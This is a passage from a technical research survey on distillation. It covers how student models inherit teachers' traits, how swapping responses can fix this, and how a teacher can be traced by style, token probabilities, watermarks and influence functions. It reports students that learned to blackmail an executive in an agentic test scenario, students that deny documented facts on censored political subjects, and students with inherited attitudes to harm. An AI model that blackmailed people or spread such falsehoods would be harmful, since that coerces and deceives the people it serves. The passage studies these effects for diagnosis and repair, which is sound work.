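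Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the training responses. When the team trained the same base model on Olmo's prompts, both traits persisted with Gemini's responses but not with Olmo's. Pretraining therefore can't have made either trait inevitable, and neither trait required Gemini's selection of prompts. That selection may still strengthen the traits, but the team didn't test this by training on Gemini's prompts with another model's responses.

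Olmo's record of not blackmailing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo almost never notices the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to blackmail when it did, so the same objection doesn't apply to it.

Google DeepMind also treats these results as evidence against subliminal learning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights and the theorem requires the same starting weights. On its own, this is moderate evidence, because two models from one company may share much of their pretraining data. Traits can also pass between models without shared weights, though *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found such transfer substantially weaker. The Kimi and GLM students are better evidence, because their traits followed those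 of teachers from other companies.

Teachers showed more date confusion than their students but blackmailed less often, so a developer can't predict a student's rate for a trait from the teacher's rate alone.

### Deleting prompts and swapping teachers

The team then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses to find out which responses mattered. When it chose between the two at random for each prompt, date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share increased. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini responses and varied more between runs.

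The team then guessed which prompts might be responsible. A judge model marked prompts where either response mentioned a date (734 of 10,000), roleplayed (540), refused the request (210) or mentioned that the model might be in a simulation (2,327). Another group was 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset within Olmo's data. For most groups, the team trained four students.

| Responses to the marked prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
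|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | No |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Keeping the date prompts but replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed date confusion, and doing the same for the roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Each of these teacher swaps changed only 5–7% of the data. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect on either trait.

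A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be the share of influence that the date prompts have over how the student treats a dated document. Let $b_1$ be the rate of date confusion that the teacher's responses to those prompts would produce on their own, and $b_2$ the rate that its other responses would produce. If the student averages the two, and the replacement teacher has no date confusion, the rates are

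$$\text{original: } m b_1+(1-m)b_2,\qquad \text{deletion: } b_2,\qquad \text{swap: } (1-m)b_2.$$

With invented values of $m=0.8$, $b_1=0.40$ and $b_2=0.35$, the student shows the trait 39% of the time originally, 35% after deletion and 7% after the swap. Deletion has little effect because the teacher's remaining responses also push the student toward the trait. The swap keeps the strong influence of the date prompts but uses it to push the student away from the trait. Using the teacher's responses only for the date prompts would give $mb_1=0.32$, which matches the finding that these responses are enough to produce the trait.

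A successful swap therefore does not prove that the swapped responses were the only source of the error. In this example, the other responses would have produced date confusion by themselves, and the replacements overrode them.

If mild examples are the explanation, they must be hard to spot, because the deletion removed every prompt where the judge detected a date in either response, even when the responses showed no confusion. Any faint remaining signal was in text where the judge detected no date. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the student generalised from such text or from a broader impression of the assistant that wrote it.

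Blackmail had more than one source. Almost every swap the team tried changed the blackmail rate, and using Gemini's responses for the 89 WildGuardMix refusals, under 1% of the data, raised it. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that students inherit this tendency. Date confusion had a more specific source, since swaps outside the date prompts changed it by no more than expected from the number of Gemini responses.

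Training data attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples. If any large part of the data can produce a trait, removing a few examples changes nothing, and each example appears harmless. Post-training diffing instead swaps responses, and can replace thousands at once without changing the prompts or shrinking the dataset. Swapping also affects the student more than deletion does, which makes changes easier to detect. However, it requires a guess about which prompts to swap and a new training run for each guess. The team arrived at roleplay only after testing each of Olmo's component datasets separately.

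### Why negative emotion behaves differently

Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, but it hardly depended on which teacher answered the prompts. This suggests that something about training on Gemini's prompts causes the negative emotion. Training on them may not teach the model how to react to repeated criticism, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Some of them may also, or instead, draw frustrated responses from the teacher that Olmo's prompts don't.

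Pretraining also seems to contribute, since the Gemini base model showed significantly more negative emotion than the Olmo base model after both were trained on the same Olmo data. Having another model answer Gemini's own prompts, then training on those answers, would help separate the explanations. If negative emotion fell, the original responses would be the cause; otherwise, it would be the prompts or pretraining.

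Changing the teacher would have done little about negative emotion on Olmo's prompts, so the blackmail result does not show that a new teacher fixes inherited traits in general.

### A replication with open models

An independent researcher has since repeated the main experiments with open models and released the code and weights, with feedback from members of the DeepMind team. The teachers and students came from different model families, which makes strict subliminal learning unlikely. Each student trained on responses to about 20,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data.

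In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the scenario. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which had already learned to chat.

| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

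The 25.8% combines three training seeds, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so chance does not explain the rise from 4.7%. Deleting the roleplay prompts, which made up 4.2% of the data, again did not reduce blackmail. Swapping the responses to those prompts removed most of the added blackmail, although the student still blackmailed more often than Qwen3.5-9B itself, whose rate was 2.0%. If Qwen's responses alone would have produced a rate of 2.0%, the averaging model gives $m=(26.2-8.7)/(26.2-2.0)\approx0.72$, meaning that 4.2% of the prompts accounted for about 72% of the influence on blackmail.

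Two other students did not learn to blackmail. Qwen3.5-9B's base model stayed at 0–1% after training on Gemma's responses, and Llama-3.2-3B reached at most 3.3%, or one rollout in 30. The Llama result is weak evidence, because nearly half of that student's responses in the scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting symbols. Qwen's result is harder to explain, because the model engaged with the scenario and used the email tool at least as consistently as Nemotron, but dismissed the affair as a private matter. Nemotron already blackmailed occasionally, so distillation may have strengthened an existing tendency, as it did with the planted list errors. No experiment has tested this explanation.

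The replication also examined political falsehoods. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors, while the Llama-3.2-3B base model denied about 1%. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as involving such subjects. The Llama student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts.

There was almost nothing to delete, so the researcher wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training set. The student's rate rose to 48% when the answers came from Qwen and fell to about 5% when they came from Gemma-3-27B, which is more honest on these subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that ordinary political content in the original data may have caused part of the effect. If so, this is another case of a filter that was too narrow.

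This result seems to conflict with the test in which GPT-OSS-120B learned finance from DeepSeek without picking up its censorship. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that the student's training data contained no China-sensitive content. Llama's training data contained almost none either, so the absence of such content does not by itself protect a student. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The finance prompts were much narrower than Olmo's. GPT-OSS was also a large model with established behaviour, while Llama-3.2-3B was a small base model that had to learn from Qwen how an assistant answers questions. Either difference could explain the results.

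The replication's results for negative emotion conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the choice of teacher hardly matters. Qwen3.5-9B's base model became more negative after training on Gemma-3-27B's responses than after training on Llama-3.1-70B's, with prompts from the same source. Gemma 3 is known for unusually despairing replies, so it may have given the student a much stronger signal than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

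Stricter filtering barely helped. A single judge pass removed 1,011 of 20,000 responses and left the student with an average score of 0.68 out of 10. Removing the 1,988 responses that any of three passes had flagged lowered the average to 0.63. Of the additional responses the stricter filter removed, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, so they were mostly borderline cases.

Date confusion had the cleanest results in the original study, but it is the one trait that nobody outside Google DeepMind has reproduced yet. The researcher asked three newer Gemini Flash models, including Gemini 3 Flash, to summarise 64 documents dated 2026 and found no doubt about the year in their responses. Seeing no cases in 64 responses is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, and the test may have been less effective than Google DeepMind's.

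Both studies depend on judge models to mark the prompts and score the trait. In one test, the only response a judge flagged as blackmail was a false alarm, in which the model had written as the executive, threatening his mistress. Such mistakes matter when the suspected cause of blackmail is roleplay, but they don't easily explain the gap between deletion and swapping, because both used the same marked prompts and scoring. The choice of prompt groups is a bigger weakness, because testing several guesses on a noisy trait increases the risk that one appears to work by chance. Google DeepMind calls its results preliminary, but the replication makes a chance result unlikely for roleplay.

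### Does the student infer a whole persona?

The persona selection model is a theory that training a student on a set of responses makes it behave like the kind of assistant that would have written all of them, including that assistant's other habits. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* applies this to distillation and argues that training a model on an earlier model's answers teaches it to be the same kind of entity. If so, deleting the responses that show a trait would fail because the remaining responses still describe an assistant that has it.

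Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* provides the best evidence that deleting the offending examples often fails. They fine-tuned a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from Olmo's SFT data and measured seven habits, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by several methods, deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

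Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the student say "your feelings are valid" less often. Training only on coding problems also brought out several of the habits, including the liberal lean, which no coding example is likely to have taught directly. The simplest explanation is that the training made the model act as an assistant, a role it already associated with these habits.

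The model could have learned the association before SFT. Olmo's pretraining ends with midtraining, a phase that already includes reasoning traces and instructions similar to the SFT data. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before midtraining, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings. But their shortened training produced a weak assistant, which gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. Some of the measured habits may therefore reflect whether it gave a usable answer.

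Deletion can work when a fault has one distinct source. As a check on their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. A judge model then picked 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of which were financial, and the rate fell to zero. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%. In the averaging model, $b_2$ was close to zero here because the harmless conversations did not point towards the fault.

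Similarly, coding data alone did not make the model refuse more often, but adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to that data did. Deletion should therefore work better on a fault that disappears when the student trains on an unrelated part of the same data.

The persona explanation does not fit the teacher swaps well. Suppose that each of Gemini's 10,000 responses is evidence for a Gemini-like assistant, and each of Olmo's is equally strong evidence against one. Deleting the responses to the date prompts leaves 9,266 for the Gemini-like assistant. Replacing them with Olmo's leaves 9,266 for and 734 against, a net of 8,532 for. A student that inferred a single persona from the net evidence would stay confused about the date in both cases, but the swap removed the confusion.

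Google DeepMind also notes that its three traits responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single quality of "Gemini-ness" behind them all. In the replication, deleting every response that mentioned names such as Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it remained just as negative. If the student had been negative only because it recognised its teacher and recalled that model's reputation, the deletion should have made it less negative.

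The evidence best fits an account in which a student model learns general tendencies from all of its teacher's output and falls back on them where its training data give no direct guidance, but examples close to the situation override them. This would explain why deleting the offending examples fails while replacing a small number of them succeeds, although no study has tested this interpretation directly.

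### Replacing responses as a repair

A teacher swap suits a developer with a black-box teacher because it requires only text. The developer needs the original prompts, a second model that doesn't show the fault, and a way to retrain the student. The replication's negative-emotion run cost about \$33 in API and training fees before filtering, so a small trial is affordable. If the original data hardly touch the subject, the developer can add new prompts with sound answers, as was done with the 660 China prompts.

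Replacing responses at random may still help when nobody can guess which prompts matter. Tang and Yen kept the questions the same and mixed responses from their harm-accepting teacher with responses from the unmodified teacher.

| Share of responses from the unmodified teacher | Qwen student avoids harm | Granite student avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 28% |
| 25% | 39% | 35% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% |
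| 75% | 49% | 47% |
| 100% | 46% | 45% |

For the Qwen student, replacing half of the responses gave a result statistically indistinguishable from replacing all of them, while Granite needed three-quarters. Accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly. A targeted swap can replace far fewer responses, but only if the developer finds the right prompts.

The second model should write new answers to the prompts rather than paraphrase the teacher's. In Tang and Yen's tests, paraphrasing the teacher's responses did not remove the inherited difference, and the paraphrasing model also influenced the students. Qwen students of the unmodified teacher avoided harm 14.5 percentage points less often than the untrained student when Ministral had paraphrased the responses, and 18.6 points more often when Granite had.

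Editing only the visible symptom may also not be enough. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from their training data, but the student used bold text as often as before. A reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing the markers from suitable examples did help, so the question is unsettled.

Later training on generally safe responses is no substitute for a tested replacement. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned their finished students on 5,000 responses from a public safety dataset, harm avoidance fell from 46% to 3% in the unmodified teacher's Qwen student and from 45% to 8% in its Granite student. Both also complied with more harmful requests. Google DeepMind has been exploring another way to add good examples, which is to train models on synthetic documents that describe positive principles. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists this work alongside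 the filter study.

A swap can also make the student less capable. *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* investigates why training on another model's text can have this effect, and reports less damage when the text was only lists of numbers. This fits the idea that the harm comes from disturbing the student's style of reasoning. A small swap limits the risk, but the developer should test the student on ordinary tasks as well as for the fault, and check the replacement teacher for faults of its own.

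Two more training runs, besides the usual repeat with a new seed, would make the result of a swap easier to interpret. In one, the developer deletes the chosen prompts, and in the other, they swap the same number of random prompts. If deletion works as well as the original swap, the developer can avoid bringing in a second teacher. If the random swap works as well, the choice of prompts didn't matter.

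## Can a student's outputs reveal which teacher it learned from?

A developer has to know which model the teacher was before they can query it or replace its responses. A downloaded set of prompts and answers may not record which model wrote the answers. The starting weights may also come from a model that was already distilled. For example, ZR1-1.5B is a further-trained version of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on responses from its reasoning model R1. Anyone who fine-tunes ZR1 therefore has R1 as an earlier teacher, whether or not they know it. Web pages in the pretraining data also add text from models that nobody chose as teachers.

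A teacher may itself have learned from another model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that the open model QwQ-32B learned from R1. Compared with its preview version, QwQ-32B had shifted further towards R1's text than towards that of any other candidate teacher, and R1 came out between the two releases. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, a student of QwQ-32B could pick up habits of R1 without being trained on any R1 responses.

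### Wording and grammar

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that comparing a student's text with that of each possible teacher was barely better than guessing at identifying which one taught it. Their students were built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the possible teachers were five open models. Classifiers that used only the similarity between texts scored about 0.52 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Measuring how predictable the student's text was to each teacher was also unreliable. For instance, some summaries by Gemma's own student were much harder for Gemma to predict than those by other models' students.

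Grammar was more informative. A part-of-speech tagger replaces each word with a tag for its grammatical type, so "Let me start" and "Help us finish" both become verb, pronoun, verb. PoS Templates, a method from Wadhwa and colleagues, trains a simple classifier on the teachers' most common four-tag sequences, then applies it to the student's responses. It identified the correct teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. But it always picks one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them.

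### How SCOUT works

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a method that also relies on grammar but does not always give an answer. It needs only text. The auditor sends the same $N$ prompts to the student, $S$, and to $K$ candidate teachers, $T_1,\dots,T_K$, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each response. Software tags the words and punctuation and counts every sequence of three, four or five tags. $\phi(M(x))$ is the list of counts for model $M$'s response to prompt $x$.

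Each candidate's profile is its average count over all the prompts:

$$\Phi(T_k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(T_k(x_i)).$$

The profiles capture recurring habits. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B writes headings such as "Step 1", Qwen-3-8B often writes "Let me", and GPT-OSS-120B drops the subjects of sentences, as in "Need third".

SCOUT then removes sequences that all the candidates use about equally. It converts each profile to shares. For each sequence, it divides the standard deviation of the share across candidates by the mean share. If a sequence makes up 2% of every profile, this ratio is 0. If its shares are 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.7%, the mean is 0.3%, the standard deviation is 0.28%, and the ratio is about 0.94. SCOUT discards the 15% of sequences with the lowest ratios.

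With the remaining counts, marked by a subscript $\lambda$, it measures how far each response is from each profile:

$$\delta_i(M,T_k)=1-\cos\big(\phi_\lambda(M(x_i)),\Phi_\lambda(T_k)\big).$$

The distance is 0 when the response uses the sequences in the same proportions as the profile, and 1 when the two have none in common.

These distances are not yet comparable, because a candidate with an ordinary style is close to everyone. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as if they were students. Let $\mu_i(T_k)$ be their average distance from $T_k$ on prompt $i$, and $\sigma(T_k)$ the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts. The student's score is

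$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big].$$

A negative score means the student is closer to the candidate than the other candidates usually are. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, but abstains if the gap to the second-lowest is smaller than a threshold fitted on students whose teachers are known.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

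| Candidate | Student's average distance | Other candidates' average distance | $\sigma$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.08 | −2.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.5 |

The student is closest to A, but so are the other candidates. The student is unusually close to B, which puts B ahead by a gap of 2.0. SCOUT would select B with a threshold of 1 and abstain with a threshold of 3.

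### Comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint

Rawat and colleagues' method, DistillDetect, uses the student's token probabilities, which a developer can compute if they have its weights. It also requires a reference, $R$, which is ideally the student's checkpoint from just before distillation. Let $\ell_M(x,y)$ be the average of $-\log p$ per token that model $M$ gives to response $y$. For a response $y^{(k)}$ by candidate $T_k$, the score is

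$$f_k=\ell_R(x,y^{(k)})-\ell_S(x,y^{(k)}).$$

Suppose training lowered the student's loss on R1's text from 0.90 to 0.60, and on another candidate's text from 0.80 to 0.72. The scores are 0.30 and 0.08, so the method identifies R1 as the teacher. If the reference had already learned from R1, its loss on R1's text might be 0.61. R1's score would then be 0.01, and another candidate could easily score higher.

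In Rawat and colleagues' own tests, DistillDetect identified the teacher almost perfectly for 19 students they had trained, and picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models distilled from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But when they scored only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy for the public models fell to zero. Those models had trained on R1's full reasoning, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a student trained on answers alone. The drop in accuracy is a problem for a developer whose old dataset contains reasoning that the provider no longer shows.

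The prompt given to the teacher also affects how well it can be identified. When the training responses came from Llama-3.3-70B with an unusual prompt template that the auditor didn't know, DistillDetect identified the right teacher for half of the students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own responses as examples raised this to three out of four.

### Twelve descendants of R1

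Jang and colleagues tested these methods on twelve public models that other groups had built from two Qwen students of R1. Ten had gone through reward-based training or self-play without any more R1 text, and the other two had been trained on more of it. Each method chose the likely teacher from ten candidates, using 200 prompts from each of two maths collections and two conversation collections. Two language models, one from Mistral and one from Upstage, also judged which candidate's style was closest to each model's. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method assigned to R1.

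| Method | Maths prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| PoS Templates | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Mistral judge | 12 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Upstage judge | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

DistillDetect's score on maths prompts dropped from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12 when the reference was wrongly a model already distilled from R1. That model had R1's traits too, so the comparison mostly picked up what later training had changed. This mistake is easy to make with a downloaded model whose history is unclear.

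SCOUT's perfect scores are less secure than they look. On maths, asking a language model worked about as well. On conversation, the result depended on how many sequences SCOUT discarded. It identified the teacher for all twelve models on both sets when it discarded 10% or 15%, but on one set it did so for only five models at 5% and one at 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe 10% to 15% as a stable range, but that range may not work for other candidates. The twelve models also share one teacher and two parents, so they are not twelve independent tests. However, SCOUT never assigned the two original Qwen models to R1, so it did not simply favour R1.

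This test doesn't show when SCOUT abstains, because every method had to choose a candidate. To test this, Jang and colleagues trained students on known teachers and tested them straight after SFT, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. SCOUT detected the teacher for 18 of 19 maths students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and it never accepted a wrong candidate when the teacher was missing. When they fitted the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, correct decisions on maths fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76. A developer investigating a new teacher would also have to set the threshold without that teacher's students. Nobody has tested abstention on models that had further training after distillation.

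### How long a teacher's style lasts

A teacher's style can persist through later training. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen series of public checkpoints, covering five teachers, through preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. On maths prompts, every checkpoint after distillation was closer to its teacher, relative to the other candidate teachers, than the starting model was. Later training did not always strengthen the style. Seven of the twelve R1 descendants showed more of it than their parents on one set of prompts, but only three did on the other.

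Further training on a second teacher's responses can quickly lead SCOUT to name that teacher. In 36 runs, Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 responses from another. SCOUT named the second teacher in 16 runs after 5% of that training, or about 40 responses, and in all 36 after 25%.

They then checked whether the first teacher was still detectable. In 18 similar runs, they removed the second teacher from the candidates and ran SCOUT again. It identified the first teacher in all 18 runs after 2% of the second round, but in only six by the end, as expected from guessing among three candidates. A developer who downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on their own teacher should therefore test the downloaded checkpoint rather than the final model.

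### What outputs alone cannot recover

The paper's appendix proves a limit that applies to any method that reads only outputs. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of responses that two possible training histories would produce, for a fixed set of prompts and sampling settings. If the two histories are equally likely beforehand, the chance of telling them apart correctly is at most

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)}{2},$$

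where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, no auditor can be right more than 55% of the time. Other prompts might separate the histories better. The theorem doesn't say how similar real histories become, and the second-teacher experiment shows only that the methods tested there lost the first teacher's signal.

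A more practical difficulty is that attribution can fail when the candidates include other students of the same teacher. With ten candidates, SCOUT assigned seven public students of R1 to the right teacher. When Jang and colleagues added the other six students to each student's list of candidates, SCOUT chose R1 for only one of the seven. PoS Templates and both judge models also fell to one correct attribution, while DistillDetect with the right reference still made six.

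The calibration can't fix this, because each candidate gets the same correction for every student. It removes a candidate's general closeness to other models but not a similarity specific to one student and one candidate, such as a shared base model. SCOUT can therefore identify a family of models more reliably than a particular member. This may not be precise enough for debugging, since R1 and a small model distilled from R1 can make quite different mistakes.

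Jang and colleagues caution that someone may have used a teacher even when the test abstains or fails to detect it, and that a positive result needs support from independent records.

### Watermarks

A watermark can give stronger evidence, but the teacher's owner has to add it before anyone collects the data. The owner uses a secret key to steer the random choice of each token. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that keep the teacher's token probabilities the same on average over keys, so a reader without the key can't distinguish the text from ordinary output. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a faint trace of the key.

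The earlier test for such a trace counts how often the student writes tokens that the key favours. It loses much of its power when the watermark depends on a longer run of preceding tokens or when the teacher wrote at a low temperature. Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, look for the trace in another way. They feed the student's text to a small fixed model and compute the gradient, the change in that model's weights that would make the text more probable. They do the same for fresh teacher text written under the real key and under $M$ decoy keys that the owner never used for its service. After removing the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, they score each key by how closely its gradient lines up with the student's. The p-value depends only on where the real key ranks:

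$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key}}{M+1}.$$

If the real key beats all of 999 decoys, $p$ is 0.001. If four decoys match or beat it, $p$ is 0.005.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of students trained on watermarked maths reasoning, compared with 29% for the earlier test. When the watermark depended on longer runs of tokens, the rates fell to 45% and 1.3%. The signal survived reinforcement learning and compression of the student's weights. Further training on unwatermarked text can weaken the watermark in the student's outputs, although it remains in the weights. A negative result applies only to the subject tested.

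An ordinary customer can't run this test without the provider's help, because it requires the secret key and the ability to generate teacher text under the decoys. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

### Tracing single sentences

SCOUT, DistillDetect and watermark tests all assess a student as a whole. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace individual sentences of its reasoning. They take a response by the distilled student and compute how probable each sentence is, given the text before it, under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they use the geometric mean,

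$$p=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\Big),$$

so that long sentences don't score lower merely for being long. Two thresholds, $\alpha$ for small differences and $\beta$ for large ones, then sort the sentences into four classes. The examples in the table are invented and use $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

| Class | Rule, applied in this order | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
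| Shared | All three probabilities within $\alpha$ of one another | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Teacher | Teacher above original student by more than $\beta$ | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Student | Original student above teacher by more than $\beta$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Boosted | Everything else | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In three public reasoning models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. In the two smaller models that DeepSeek distilled, boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Distillation may therefore strengthen a student's existing faults as well as add the teacher's. This is a correlation, since Liu and colleagues did not test whether removing the boosted sentences improved the answers.

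The method doesn't work with a teacher that returns only text, because it requires the teacher's probability for a sentence that the student wrote. Estimating this probability by sampling is impractical. If the teacher gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.8, it will write exactly that sentence about once in 87 attempts ($0.8^{20}\approx0.0115$). At 0.5 per token, it will do so about once in a million. The developer would have to repeat this for every sentence, through an API that lets the teacher continue from the middle of the student's reasoning. An API that reports probabilities only for the tokens the teacher generates doesn't help either.

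### Why finding the teacher does not explain the error

If SCOUT identifies R1 as the teacher of the student that adds percentages it should compound, the error may still not have come from R1. SCOUT treats "Add the percentages" and "Multiply the factors" as the same sequence because each is a verb, an article and a noun, so it would still identify R1 even if R1 always compounded correctly. A watermark has a similar limitation, because it shows that the student trained on the teacher's text but not which behaviours came from that text. Sentence-level tracing gets closer to the error, but it attributes a sentence to the teacher when the teacher was much more likely to write it than the original student. The student could have learned that sentence from another teacher with similar habits.

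A student might also keep a teacher's fault after losing the teacher's style. In Tang and Yen's experiments, an inherited attitude to harm persisted even when another model rewrote the training responses. SCOUT might well identify the rewriting model as such a student's teacher, though nobody has tested this.

Identifying a likely teacher is still useful because the developer then knows which model to query with the failing questions and whose responses to replace in a retraining test. These tests can show whether the teacher caused the error, and they matter most when a student has had several teachers. In Jang and colleagues' second-teacher runs, median accuracy on two maths benchmarks rose by 14 percentage points when the second teacher was the stronger one, and fell by 11 and 14 points when it was the weaker. The student's abilities changed along with its style. But the runs included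 no students trained on the second teacher alone, so they can't show how much of the first teacher's influence remained. They also didn't measure whether the first teacher's particular errors faded as quickly as its phrasing.

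## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

A developer who has identified the teacher may still have tens of thousands of its responses and no idea which ones taught the student a fault. Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change without particular training examples. The most direct measure is leave-one-out influence, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define as

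$$\text{Inf}(z)=m(\theta(D))-m(\theta(D\setminus z)).$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $z$ is one example in it, $\theta(D)$ is the weights that training on $D$ produces, and $m$ is a measurement of the trained model. For the student that adds percentages when it should compound them, $m$ could be its loss on the wrong answer "30%". The loss is low when the student assigns that answer a high probability, so a negative influence means the example made the wrong answer more probable. Computing the influence of each of 20,000 responses exactly would take 20,000 extra training runs.

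### Estimating an example's effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the same quantity from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. The gradient, or slope, of $R$ is zero there. Now give one example $z$ slightly more weight by adding $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$, which moves the minimum to $\theta_\varepsilon$. The slope of the new total is zero at the new minimum:

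$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the two minima are close together and $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)\approx H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of $R$ and measures how fast its slope changes in each direction. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

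The loss on a test answer, $z_{\text{test}}$, changes by its own gradient times this movement. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right measures how strongly, and in which direction, the training example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss on the other examples curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat. The gradient on the left converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss. Removing an example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so leave-one-out influence is about $\mathcal I/n$.

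For example, a model might have a single weight, $\theta$, which it gives as its answer to every question. Nine training examples have the answer 2 and one has the answer 12. If the loss is $(\theta-y)^2$, training sets the weight to the mean, $\hat\theta=3$, and $H=2$. The developer wants to know which examples moved the model towards a faulty answer of 5. The loss on that answer is 4 and its gradient is $2(3-5)=-4$.

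| Training answer | Its gradient | Influence | Estimated change in test loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.43 |
| 12 | −18 | −36 | +3.6 | +5 |

The formula correctly identifies the 12 as the example that made 5 more probable. It is accurate for an ordinary example but underestimates the effect of the unusual 12, because removing the 12 changes the weight too much for a small-change approximation.

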